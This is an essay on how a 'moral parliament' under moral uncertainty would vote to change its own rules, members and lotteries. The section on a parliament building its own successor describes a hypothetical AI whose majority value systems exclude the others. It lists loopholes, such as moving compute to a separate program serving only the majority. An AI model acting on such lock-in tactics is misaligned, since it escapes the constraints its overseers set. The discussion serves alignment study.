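# How a moral parliament would vote on changing itself: voting rules, seat weights, membership and disagreement points

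## Moral uncertainty, the parliament of theories and self-amendment

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right that would remain even if a person knew every relevant fact. Someone may know exactly how a pig lived and died and still not know whether it is wrong to eat it. One proposal for deciding what to do under moral uncertainty is to imagine a parliament with delegates for each moral theory the person finds plausible, and to do whatever the parliament decides. Philosophers have worked out in some detail how such a parliament might choose what to eat or which charity to support, but they have written far less about how it would handle a proposal to change its own rules.

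In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use a case they call Kira's Dinner. Kira has to order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. The pie would be best for her own welfare and the curry worst. She divides her belief among four moral views.

| Moral view | Kira's credence | Central claim | Meals it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie |
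| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | The welfare of many animals matters, pigs included, but that of clams is negligible | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | The welfare of all animals matters, clams included | Lentil curry |
| No Pork | 20% | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or lentil curry |

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a moral theory being correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define an option's choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Some theories only rank the options. Others also imply how much better one option is than another, so a number on the theory's own scale can express each option's choiceworthiness. The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so doubling all of a theory's numbers or adding ten to each doesn't change the theory.

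### Following one theory, or averaging them all

The simplest rule for Kira is "my favourite theory", under which she acts on the theory in which she has the highest credence. She then eats the pie, although 60 percent of her credence lies with views that forbid it. The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine a person with 90 percent credence in utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism. If her credence in utilitarianism is split equally among ten slightly different versions, each has 9 percent, egoism becomes the favourite, and she must do something she is 90 percent sure is wrong. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, he did so because the rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than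 some alternative series on every theory the agent takes seriously.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes maximising expected choiceworthiness as the most popular rule. The agent multiplies each theory's score for an option by her credence in that theory, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Kira's case doesn't include scores, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare both score linguine one unit above curry, because it is better for Kira, and Animal Welfare scores curry *x* units above linguine, because of the clams. No Pork gives the two the same score. Linguine then has 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 units in its favour and curry has 0.1*x*, so curry wins if *x* is greater than 7. Newberry and Ord find it plausible that the animals' stakes are high enough for this rule to recommend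 curry.

They also describe a rule called "my favourite option", which picks the option most likely to be permissible. For Kira that is the linguine, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible. So each of the three rules picks a different plate for her, even though her moral beliefs stay the same.

The first of two well-known problems with averaging is that it needs a way to compare choiceworthiness across theories. The sum above worked because the three welfare views can share a unit, a given amount of Kira's own welfare. No Pork has no such unit. To weigh the pie, Kira would have to know how much lost welfare equals one breach of an absolute ban, and neither the welfare views nor No Pork gives a way to work that out. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a starker case, in which an agent can kill one innocent person to save five and divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism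 and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. Under averaging, she should kill if four net deaths weigh more on the utilitarian theory than a forbidden killing weighs on the other, but it is not obvious that this comparison means anything. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have proposed rescaling the theories so that each one's scores have the same variance over all possible options. But there are infinitely many options, so the calculation requires weighting them, and no weighting stands out as the right one.

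The other problem is fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because its stakes are huge. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. If Kira has a credence of one in ten thousand in a theory, and one option is a single unit better than another on every other theory Kira finds credible, the first theory can still reverse the verdict once its stakes exceed about ten thousand units. There is no limit to the stakes a theory can posit. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the problem and offers two rules that avoid it, one based on a trimmed mean of the theories' scores and one on the median. Not everyone thinks fanaticism needs to be avoided. The standard ways to avoid it are to ignore small probabilities or to cap moral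 value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists serious objections to both.

### The parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the parliamentary model in 2009, drawing on joint work with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's version, the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes (a rule called proportional chances voting), but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. This false belief gives every vote some value, so a bloc with 51 percent has a reason to bargain with the other 49 percent. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly but might give some income to reducing existential risk,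 an issue on which the utilitarian delegates would use most of their influence.

Kira's parliament has a hundred seats, divided 40, 30, 10 and 20. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie, ten strongly object to the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the talks to end with curry. This is their judgement of how the negotiation would go, not a result derived from a formal model. The set-up deals with both of the troubles above because a theory's power depends on its number of seats. No one has to convert one theory's scores into another's, and delegates who see enormous stakes everywhere get no extra votes.

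Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and one ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The order of votes can therefore decide the result. If the delegates vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, they end with C; if they begin with B against C and then put the winner against A, they end with A. Bostrom admitted that he had no rule for setting the agenda and called the proposal "far from a complete formal model". A 2014 LessWrong discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, opens with that remark.

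Later writers filled the gap in two ways. In Newberry and Ord's version, delegates trade votes and look for compromises before voting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a negotiation between the theories and use a formula called the Nash bargaining solution to determine the result. A theory's seat weight is its share of the delegates in the voting version and its share of the bargaining power in the bargaining version. The bargaining version also requires information about how much better each theory rates one option than another, whereas a ballot records only what each delegate voted for. It also requires a disagreement point, which is the outcome, in each theory's own terms, that is assumed to follow if the theories don't reach an agreement.

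A case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows why the disagreement point matters. Jane is giving away her savings and is torn evenly between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which favours a contraception programme. If the fallback is for each side to spend half the money on its own favourite, the two gifts cancel out and achieve nothing by either side's standards. Bed nets against malaria are better than nothing on both theories, so the two representatives could agree to fund them, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think that Jane should give everything to bed nets. But if all the money would go to the fertility programme without a deal, the utilitarian representative has no reason to accept bed nets, even though Jane's credences and the charities are the same.

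### Motions about the parliament itself

Self-amendment is a decision, made under the parliament's current rules, to change its voting rule, seat weights, membership or disagreement point. Suppose Kira's delegates expect to meet again tomorrow. They could change the voting rule by replacing proportional chances with simple majority, or the seat weights by giving each view 25 seats, whatever Kira believes. They could change the membership if, for instance, the sixty delegates who oppose pork voted to expel the forty from Human Welfare. They could also change the disagreement point so that, when talks break down, Kira eats curry instead of a meal chosen by a lottery weighted by credence.

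Seats can also change without any amendment. If Kira reads a good argument about clams and her credence in Animal Welfare doubles to 20 percent, that theory gains ten delegates and the other views lose ten between them. An amendment to the seat weights breaks this link between power and credence, because delegates can give a theory more influence without making it more likely to be true. Expulsion can break the link permanently. If Human Welfare were expelled and Kira later became nearly certain of it, it would have no delegates to propose its return. A change like this, which no one can later reverse under the rules it creates, is called a lock-in.

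Self-amendment differs from a regress that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. A person unsure which moral theory is correct may also be unsure which rule for handling moral uncertainty is correct, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Brian Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project of finding such a rule, while Philip Trammell has shown that under moderately strong assumptions the rival rules come to agree on the options at some level. The agent in the regress is looking for the correct rule, whereas delegates in a parliament look for the rule that will best serve their theory, which may be one that Kira herself has no reason to think correct.

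Kira's three dinners show how much the delegates could have at stake in choosing a voting rule. Newberry and Ord observe that each of the rules above corresponds to a kind of parliament. "My favourite theory" gives all power to the largest party. "My favourite option" amounts to approval voting, in which each delegate approves any number of options, and maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to range voting, in which delegates score every option, with deals and tactical voting banned in both cases. Newberry and Ord do not put these rules to a vote, but the table of permitted meals is enough to work out a simple one. Assume that range voting would produce curry, and that the delegates choose among the three rules by plurality, without negotiating. Human Welfare's 40 delegates back largest-party rule, which gets them the pie. Vertebrate Welfare's 30 back approval voting, which gets them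 linguine, and Animal Welfare's 10 back range voting. No Pork's 20 delegates would accept linguine or curry, but their choice between the two corresponding rules decides the outcome. If they back approval voting, it wins with 50 votes. If they back range voting, the count is 40, 30 and 30, so largest-party rule wins and Kira eats the pie, the only one of the three meals that No Pork forbids.

### Why the published models leave the question out

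This question cannot arise in most of the literature, because the things an amendment would change are treated as fixed. MacAskill and colleagues ask which options are appropriate given a set of credences and a set of options. Newberry and Ord adopt the same convention and use it to set aside how the parliament comes into being; they imagine it appearing, already in session, whenever a morally uncertain decision arises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories, options, credences and disagreement point as inputs to a bargaining problem. The output is a choice among the options, which does not change the inputs. They add that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement. The modeller, not the delegates, therefore has to select a disagreement point that makes the bargaining theory give satisfactory answers.

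A model of one isolated decision also leaves out time. A new voting rule matters only if there are later votes for it to govern, and such a model has none. Newberry and Ord consider a parliament that meets only once, to settle every choice of the agent's life. Such a parliament would have no use for self-amendment. They reject it as impractical and prefer a parliament that convenes as suitable decisions come up, where delegates could gain by changing the rules for next time. However, they leave open when to convene it, how to set its motions and when it may repeal its earlier policies.

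The question can still be answered. MacAskill and colleagues allow an option to be an act, a plan or anything else that can be the subject of choice, so "adopt majority rule from tomorrow" qualifies. To put such a motion into a published model, one lists the decisions the parliament will face and works out what it would do in each under the old rule and under the new one. One then scores the motion for each theory by how much better or worse the results are, by that theory's standards, under the new rule. Assuming a different list of future decisions can turn a theory's delegates from supporters of a motion into opponents.

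Few sources directly address self-amendment by moral parliaments, so what follows combines published models with worked calculations and labels each as such. The most direct treatment of a change in membership is a single comment in the LessWrong discussion, about a parliament that has to design its own successor.

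## A parliament that builds its own successor

In a comment on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a participant in two MIRIx workshops in Boston described a problem that the people there had been unable to solve. (MIRIx workshops were locally organised research meetings supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.) Suppose an AI's values come from a parliament of several value systems, which decide by something like a vote, and the AI is about to build a more powerful successor. It could build one that represents only some of those value systems. Those included will favour this and the rest will oppose it. If the supporters have enough votes, the others will permanently lose their influence. The workshop participants called this the problem of ensemble stability.

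They saw two possible remedies. One was a voting system that reliably never excludes anyone, but nothing they tried worked. The other was a special rule for votes on successors, which would need a definition of "building a successor" without loopholes. The commenter thought this would be hard to write. Loopholes are easy to invent. If every successor must give each theory its present share of the seats, a majority can leave the successor alone and transfer the AI's money and computers to a separate program that serves only the majority. If the rule also covers separate programs, the majority can keep a rival theory's name and seats but change what its delegates want.

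Another commenter replied that the exclusion is almost equivalent to a majority forming a voting bloc it can never dissolve. Delegates in such a bloc settle every question among themselves and then vote as one, so the other delegates keep their seats but have nothing to bargain with. The commenter saw only one difference, which was how each manoeuvre interacts with the pretended lottery in Bostrom's version. A rule about successors would not stop such a bloc, and a ban on all voting deals would remove the bargaining that gives small theories their influence.

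The same commenter suggested that the delegates agree in advance not to vote for any exclusions. Such an agreement is in each delegate's interest before they know which exclusions will come up and in what order. But some delegates might refuse to sign if they knew they would get the chance to exclude their opponents first. The commenter thought this would depend on how much of their theory's potential value the delegates expected to get from negotiation.

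Suppose that if three theories of equal size all keep negotiating, each gets 45 percent of what sole control would give it, and that if two of them shut out the third, those two get 60 percent each and the third gets nothing. A delegate who thinks each theory is equally likely to be shut out expects two thirds of 60 percent, or 40 percent, without the agreement and so signs it, but a delegate whose motion comes up first expects 60 percent and refuses. Signing is the better choice for a delegate whose chance of staying in without the agreement is below 75 percent.

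The agreement also needs a way to bind the delegates. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter argued that without enforceable contracts, the order of votes becomes very important and trading largely breaks down. The commenter proposed letting delegates sell their votes outright, since a seller can't take a vote back. This works for a particular ballot but less well for a promise never to support an exclusion, because a majority that can rewrite the rules can also release itself from the promise.

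### Looking one vote ahead

Another possible protection is that delegates may fear what happens after the first exclusion. Suppose a parliament has 40 utilitarian delegates, 35 Kantians and 25 virtue ethicists. A simple majority decides what its successor will be like, and any theories that remain keep their current numbers of seats.

If the delegates are short-sighted, a motion to leave out virtue ethics passes by 75 votes to 25. The utilitarians then have 40 of the 75 remaining seats, a majority, so they can leave out the Kantians on their own when the parliament builds its next successor. After two votes, a theory in which the agent has 40 percent credence controls everything. The outcome depends on the order of the motions. If the first motion had been to leave out utilitarianism, the Kantians and virtue ethicists would have carried it by 60 to 40, and the Kantians, with 35 of the 60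 remaining seats, would have ended up in sole control.

Far-sighted Kantians vote against excluding virtue ethics because they foresee that they would be excluded next. The virtue ethicists refuse to join either larger theory in excluding the other, because their partner would then outnumber them and exclude them too. Every possible pair has a weaker partner who would regret joining, so no exclusion passes and all three theories survive, even if no delegate is tolerant or keeps promises.

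The Kantians would have to be very short-sighted to make the mistake. Leaving out virtue ethics raises their share of the seats from 35 to 47 percent until the next successor is built, when it falls to zero. If the parliament builds successors at regular intervals and the Kantians value influence in proportion to their share, the exchange benefits them only if they value each interval less than a quarter as much as the one before. This is more likely when the intervals are long, and at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, 14 years is enough. Delegates for a theory that gives the future full weight, as total utilitarianism usually does, would be much less likely to make the mistake.

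### Self-enforcing coalitions

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) develops the general theory. It studies juntas, politburos and similar groups, whose members can remove one another and cannot make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power. A coalition can permanently expel everyone else if its share of the group's total power exceeds a set threshold, which is at least one half. Every member wants to be in the final ruling coalition and to hold as large a share of its power as possible. Members who end up outside don't care who rules.

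A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition within it is both strong enough to expel the rest and self-enforcing itself. Because this definition refers to itself, one applies it by starting with the smallest coalitions. A single member is self-enforcing because there is nobody to expel. Under majority rule, two members with unequal power are not, because the stronger can expel the weaker. Three members with unequal power are self-enforcing if none has more than half of their combined power. Any two of them could expel the third, but that pair would not be self-enforcing, so its weaker member would refuse.

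Let γ(X) be the total power of a group X and α the threshold. A coalition Y within X can take over if γ(Y) > α·γ(X). The ruling coalition is the least powerful self-enforcing coalition that can take over. If there is none, everyone in X stays.

The main theorem shows that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The first three require the ruling coalition to consist of existing members, have enough power to win, and be self-enforcing. Under the fourth, the coalition with the least total power among those that meet these conditions prevails, because each of its members then has a larger share. The theorem also shows that the rule always picks a single coalition if no two coalitions have exactly the same power. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a game in which members take turns to propose coalitions and vote on them, with a small penalty for each round. If everyone looks ahead,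 the game ends with the same ruling coalition, after at most one round of expulsions.

In the 40/35/25 parliament everybody stays, but adding a fourth theory can change that. Suppose there are 38 utilitarians, 29 Kantians, 21 virtue ethicists and 12 egoists. No theory has a majority and no pair is self-enforcing, so only the coalitions of three need checking.

| Coalition | Total seats | Seats of its largest theory | Self-enforcing under majority rule? |
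|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, Kantian, virtue | 88 | 38 | Yes |
| Utilitarian, Kantian, egoist | 79 | 38 | Yes |
| Utilitarian, virtue, egoist | 71 | 38 | No, 38 is more than half |
| Kantian, virtue, egoist | 62 | 29 | Yes |

The smallest self-enforcing coalition has 62 seats, so the model predicts that the three smaller theories will expel the utilitarians. This raises the Kantians' share from 29 to 47 percent, the virtue ethicists' from 21 to 34 and the egoists' from 12 to 19. The three are then safe from one another. Any two could outvote and expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker has reason to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar example in which members with power 3, 4 and 5 expel a member with power 10.

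These seats break one of the paper's conditions, because the utilitarians and egoists together have 50 seats and so do the Kantians and virtue ethicists. The tie is harmless, since neither pair has a majority and neither would be self-enforcing if it had one. Moving one seat from virtue ethics to egoism removes every tie and leaves the prediction unchanged.

Other small changes in seats can also change which theory is expelled. If three seats move from virtue ethics to the Kantians, the Kantians have 32 of the 62 seats in the alliance against the utilitarians. They could then expel their two allies, so those allies would not join. The smallest self-enforcing coalition that can win is now the utilitarians, Kantians and egoists, with 82 seats, and it expels virtue ethics. Under the original allocation, the utilitarians could also save themselves by giving up ten of their 38 seats. With 28,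 they could join the virtue ethicists and egoists in a coalition of 61, one seat smaller than the coalition against them, and expel the Kantians instead. The Kantians could respond by giving up two seats.

This is a bad way for the agent to lose a theory. In the original case, the parliament expels the view the agent thinks most likely to be correct, and does so because that view has the most seats.

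### Binding charters and larger majorities

In these examples, a theory is safe from expulsion only because the delegates who could expel it can't trust each other. A parliament that designs its own successor may be able to remove that obstacle by writing the successor's code so that no further expulsion is possible, or by replacing the parliament with a fixed weighted sum of the surviving theories' values. Either guarantee would be more reliable than any available to a junta.

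If such a charter is available, the 40/35/25 parliament is no longer stable. The Kantians and virtue ethicists can guarantee each other's seats and leave out the utilitarians. Their 60 seats are the smallest majority that any of the groups can form together, which is the kind of coalition the political scientist William Riker predicted in 1962. In the parliament of four, the smallest majority is the 59 seats of the utilitarians and virtue ethicists, so the utilitarians now gain, although they lost when promises could not bind.

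Acemoglu and colleagues show that requiring a larger majority for expulsions does not necessarily produce a larger ruling coalition. A higher threshold makes it harder to expel people now, but it also protects the members of a small coalition from each other afterwards. Under a two-thirds rule, the utilitarians and Kantians in the parliament of three can expel the virtue ethicists with 75 votes. The utilitarians could not then expel the Kantians, because they would hold only 40 of the remaining 75 seats, which is less than two thirds. Virtue ethics was safe under simple majority rule. To make it safe again, the threshold would have to rise above 75 of the 100 votes.

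The table applies each arrangement to both parliaments. These are calculations from the model, not results in the paper.

| Rule for expulsions | Who remains from 40/35/25 | Who remains from 38/29/21/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, no binding charter | All three | Kantian, virtue, egoist |
| Simple majority, binding charter | Kantian, virtue | Utilitarian, virtue |
| Two-thirds majority, no binding charter | Utilitarian, Kantian | Utilitarian, Kantian |

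### Do moral theories want power?

The assumption that members care only about their share of power fits moral theories least well, because a theory's delegates want power for what they can do with it, not for its own sake as a general might. One commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested that delegates might all place a roughly equal value on "total say in the parliament", for example on a 1 percent chance of getting their way before anything else happens. The commenter wanted a common unit for valuing trades and was not sure the idea would work. If it did, the assumption would be more reasonable. The idea is most plausible for theories with opinions on almost everything, when nobody knows which decisions are coming.

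Kira's No Pork delegates, by contrast, care only about keeping pork off the menu, and once it is off they have no use for more seats. If the present parliament already settles on curry, as Newberry and Ord expect, the No Pork delegates have no reason to expel anybody. They also have little reason to fear expulsion by Vertebrate Welfare, whose delegates would choose linguine for Kira, a meal No Pork permits. If Human Welfare looked likely to win, the No Pork delegates could join a coalition against it without worrying about what their allies might do next.

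The same is true of theories that largely agree. Suppose two similar versions of Kantian ethics held the 35 and 25 seats in the parliament of three. The smaller version might get half of what it wants from the current parliament and nine tenths from one that the larger version controlled. It would then vote to expel the utilitarians even if it were certain to be expelled afterwards. Fear of being expelled later prevents a coalition only if its members would do badly under each other's control, and many moral theories are closely related.

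The assumption of fixed power also fits badly, because credences change. Suppose the parliament of three leaves out virtue ethics, and years pass before it builds another successor. By then, new arguments might have put the Kantians ahead of the utilitarians, and whichever group is ahead will take all the power. If delegates value influence in proportion to their share, and we ignore what they gain in the meantime, the Kantians will accept this gamble when their chance of overtaking the utilitarians is above 35 percent, and the utilitarians will accept it when that chance is below 60 percent. Between those figures, both vote to leave out virtue ethics. Uncertainty about future credences can therefore remove the protection that foresight gave.

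It is reasonable to assume that expulsion is permanent for an AI whose successor contains no trace of the expelled theory, but not for a person like Kira, who can give the theory its seats back unless the rules forbid it.

The result also depends on delegates being able to look ahead. Another commenter in the 2014 discussion worried that intelligent delegates would invent unexpected tactics, and proposed giving each one a deterministic algorithm for deciding which deals to accept. That might prevent some threats, but if the algorithm evaluated only the current deal, the Kantians would accept the pact against virtue ethics and lose everything at the next vote.

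Exact ties cause problems too, and they are more likely in a moral parliament than in a junta because people tend to give their credences in round numbers. If three theories each have a third of the seats, any two can expel the third, and neither can then expel the other because neither has a majority. With 35, 33 and 32 seats, all three are safe, because expelling any one would give the larger of the remaining two a majority, and the smaller would be expelled next.

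### Admitting a new theory

An agent may also come across a theory it had never considered. Normally the agent's credence in the theory would determine its seats without a vote. If the sitting delegates do have a vote, and care about their share of power, they may not always refuse, even though a newcomer dilutes everyone's share. Acemoglu and colleagues show that under majority rule, adding one member to a self-enforcing coalition always makes it stop being self-enforcing (again leaving ties aside). Some member must then be removed, though not necessarily the newcomer.

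Suppose egoists apply to join the parliament of 40 utilitarians, 35 Kantians and 25 virtue ethicists, bringing extra seats with them. With 4 seats, they are too weak to be useful to anyone, and the other three groups would expel them. With 8, they and the Kantians together have 43 seats against the utilitarians' 40, so the Kantians can join the utilitarians in expelling the virtue ethicists without risking expulsion next. With 12, the egoists can protect the virtue ethicists from the Kantians by 37 votes to 35. The Kantians and virtue ethicists, who hold 60 of the original 100 seats, then have a reason to admit the egoists and expel the utilitarians. The same prediction holds for any newcomer with more than 10 and fewer than 40 seats.

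## A proportional-chances parliament votes on its voting rule

Under majority rule, a theory with 40 percent of the seats can lose every vote. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord's version of the moral parliament uses proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The same lottery would decide a motion to abolish it, and delegates who lose that vote can call another.

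### How the lottery works

Before voting on a motion, delegates can negotiate by proposing new options, trading votes and agreeing on compromises. Each delegate then casts one vote for one of the options. If 70 vote for curry and 30 for linguine, curry has a 70 percent chance of winning.

Proportional-chances voting is older than the moral parliament. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed electing each member of a legislature by drawing one ballot at random, so that a candidate with 60 percent of the vote would have a 60 percent chance of the seat. Amar thought this workable only for choosing representatives, who would then decide on policy. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argued that groups could also use it to make decisions directly. Every voter has the same chance of casting the deciding ballot, so Saunders counts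 the method as democratic and egalitarian even though the majority sometimes loses. A closely related procedure is called "random dictator". Newberry and Ord avoid that name because delegates bargain before they vote, and the deciding vote may be for a compromise.

They give two reasons for using proportional-chances voting. The first is that it avoids a tyranny of the majority, since even a theory with 10 seats has a 10 percent chance of getting its way on any motion. Saunders makes this argument for permanent minorities, who can vote under majority rule but have no influence. A theory with 40 percent credence is a permanent minority if a single rival has the other 60 percent and the agent's beliefs are stable.

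The other reason is that the lottery encourages compromise. Suppose the 90 egoists and 10 utilitarians of Bostrom's example are deciding what to do with the agent's income. Without a deal, there is a 10 percent chance that the agent gives all of it away. A guaranteed gift of 15 percent is better for the utilitarians if they value gifts in proportion to their size. The egoists would probably accept it too, since losing all of the income is far more than ten times as bad for the agent as losing a small part of it.

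Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness would miss. Suppose each of two theories scores its own favourite option 1 and the other's favourite 0, and both score a compromise 0.45. However the theories are weighted, one of the two favourites has an average score of at least 0.5, so averaging never selects the compromise. A simple calculation suggests that the lottery wouldn't select it either, because delegates for a theory with at least half the seats expect at least 0.5 from the lottery and would refuse 0.45. The parliament would choose this compromise in a single isolated vote only if its delegates were averse to risk.

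### The objection Newberry and Ord raise themselves

Newberry and Ord regard cycles in a parliament's majority preferences as a major theoretical defect. These cycles can lead a parliament that makes each decision separately to a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series.

They give no numbers, but a small example shows how it happens. Three theories have equal credence, and three motions come up one after another. Each motion gives two theories one unit and takes three from the third, and each theory loses once. Under plurality voting, every motion passes by two to one, and every theory ends up one unit worse off than if all three had been rejected. Under the lottery, each motion passes with a probability of two thirds, so each theory expects to lose two thirds of a unit. If the motions came up together, the delegates would agree to reject them all.

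Bundling decisions reduces the problem, and settling everything at once eliminates it. But Newberry and Ord say that a decision about everything is too complex to offer much practical guidance, and they doubt that the problem has a solution without drawbacks. Nick Beckstead showed in 2013 that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach gives too much weight to small chances of enormous stakes (fanaticism), gives them too little weight, or leads to cyclical preferences. Newberry and Ord therefore think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting cycles.

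### Calling the same vote again

The results below on votes about the lottery itself are new calculations using Newberry and Ord's model and invented numbers. The agent has 60 percent credence in egoism and 40 percent in utilitarianism. Each theory's score for the future ranges from 0, if every decision follows the other theory, to 1, if every decision follows that theory. Delegates maximise their theory's expected score, and the agent's credences stay fixed unless stated otherwise.

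Suppose the lottery is real and the egoists propose replacing it with plurality rule. They have 60 votes, so the motion has a 60 percent chance of passing. If it passes, the change is locked in, because the egoists will win every later vote, including any vote on bringing the lottery back. If it fails, nothing changes and the egoists can propose it again the next day.

Karnofsky noticed this weakness in a footnote to *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, an essay on designing institutions from scratch. He asks what stops someone who lost the draw from requesting the same vote again, or a very similar one, and how this would affect the negotiations. Votes on dinner are fairly safe because Kira eats dinner only once an evening, but a motion about the rules can come up at any time.

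| Votes on adopting plurality rule | Chance that the lottery survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% |

The chance that the lottery survives *n* votes is 0.4 to the power *n*. If the egoists call a vote before every ordinary decision, the expected number of decisions taken under the lottery is 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on, which adds up to two thirds of a decision, however long the parliament sits.

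Small theories can use the same tactic. Plurality rule would leave them with nothing, but they can propose that they alone make all future decisions. A theory with 5 seats has a better than even chance of passing this within 14 attempts, and a 90 percent chance within 45. A theory with a tiny credence can therefore take control just by repeating its proposal, without the enormous stakes it would need under averaging.

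When both sides can call votes, the order of proposals strongly affects who wins. Suppose the egoists and utilitarians take turns proposing permanent rule by their own theory. If the egoists go first, they have a 79 percent chance of eventually taking control. If the utilitarians go first, they have a 53 percent chance, even though they hold only 40 seats.

Some evidence suggests that people choose voting rules in this self-interested way. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, ran an online experiment in which 616 people voted in groups of five on how to divide money. They played eight rounds under plurality voting and eight under MaxParC, a method that gives minorities a proportional share of the winning probability. Each participant then chose which method to use for the final rounds. Only 32 percent chose MaxParC,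 and people whose interests usually matched the majority's were significantly more likely to choose plurality. Self-interest doesn't fully explain this result, since Heitzig and colleagues had calculated that 44.8 percent would choose MaxParC if everyone were rational and selfish. Participants who found MaxParC difficult tended to avoid it, which idealised delegates would have no reason to do.

### One draw for everything

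Now suppose the parliament holds a single ballot between permanent rule by egoism and permanent rule by utilitarianism, so one draw settles every future decision. The egoists expect 0.6 and the utilitarians 0.4. These figures are the random dictator point, the expected result of a lottery that gives each theory its favourite outcome with a probability equal to its credence.

Separate lotteries for every decision would give the same averages, if the delegates made no deals, but with much less risk. Over 100 equally important decisions, the utilitarians would win between 30 and 50 about 97 percent of the time. If one draw settled all 100, they would have a 60 percent chance of winning none. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, point out that lottery methods are fair because wins and losses even out over many decisions.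 They write that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. The 2024 paper recommends such methods for decisions that are frequent and not momentous, but the choice of a permanent rule is rare and momentous.

There is a 40 percent chance that the agent must live by utilitarianism permanently, even if later arguments reduce its credence in that theory to 5 percent. Delegates who care only about their expected score don't mind this risk, but the agent might.

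Both groups can do better by dividing the decisions between them. Suppose 80 percent of what matters to the egoists depends on how the agent spends time and 20 percent on how the agent spends money. For the utilitarians, 30 percent depends on time and 70 percent on money. A permanent charter that lets the egoists decide about time and the utilitarians about money is worth 0.8 to the egoists and 0.7 to the utilitarians, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 from the draw. If all 100 delegates vote for the charter, it is certain to win.

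Both sides would also prefer some other charters to the draw. The egoists could demand control of up to three sevenths of the money before the utilitarians would prefer the draw. Proportional chances voting doesn't determine which of these charters the delegates will settle on.

It also doesn't guarantee that they will vote for the charter they agreed on. The table shows each theory's expected score if the delegates of each side vote as a bloc.

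| Egoists vote for | Utilitarians vote for | Egoists expect | Utilitarians expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | The charter | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Egoist rule | The charter | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| The charter | Utilitarian rule | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Egoist rule | Utilitarian rule | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Egoists gain by voting for egoist rule, and utilitarians by voting for utilitarian rule, whatever the other side does. Without a binding deal, both sides end up in the bottom row. Heitzig and colleagues point out more generally that a plain random ballot gives voters no incentive to choose a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice. Newberry and Ord's claim about compromise therefore depends on enforceable deals. They let delegates make deals during the negotiating period but don't specify what would make delegates keep them.

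MaxParC builds the enforcement into the ballot. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 13 means "count me as approving this if fewer than 13 percent of voters don't approve it". The method works out who approves what, draws one ballot at random, and picks whichever option approved on that ballot has the most approvals overall. In the 60/40 parliament, every delegate could rate the charter at 1 and their own theory's permanent rule at 100. Each would then approve the charter only if everybody else did. The charter would be certain to win, but if either side withdrew its support, all the other approvals would lapse and the two permanent rules would again have chances of 0.6 and 0.4.

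Even with enforceable deals, the egoists might prefer to delay signing the charter. If only they can call votes on the rules, they can try once for plurality rule and accept the charter if they fail. This is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 to them, compared with 0.8 for signing at once, and it leaves the utilitarians with 0.28. But if the utilitarians can respond to a failed attempt by proposing permanent utilitarian rule, with the charter as the fallback, the egoists' expected score from trying first drops to 0.79, just below what they would get by signing at once. This partly answers Karnofsky's question about negotiation. Repeated votes destroy this compromise if one side controls the agenda, but may preserve it if each side can threaten the other with a vote.

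### When the lottery is only pretended

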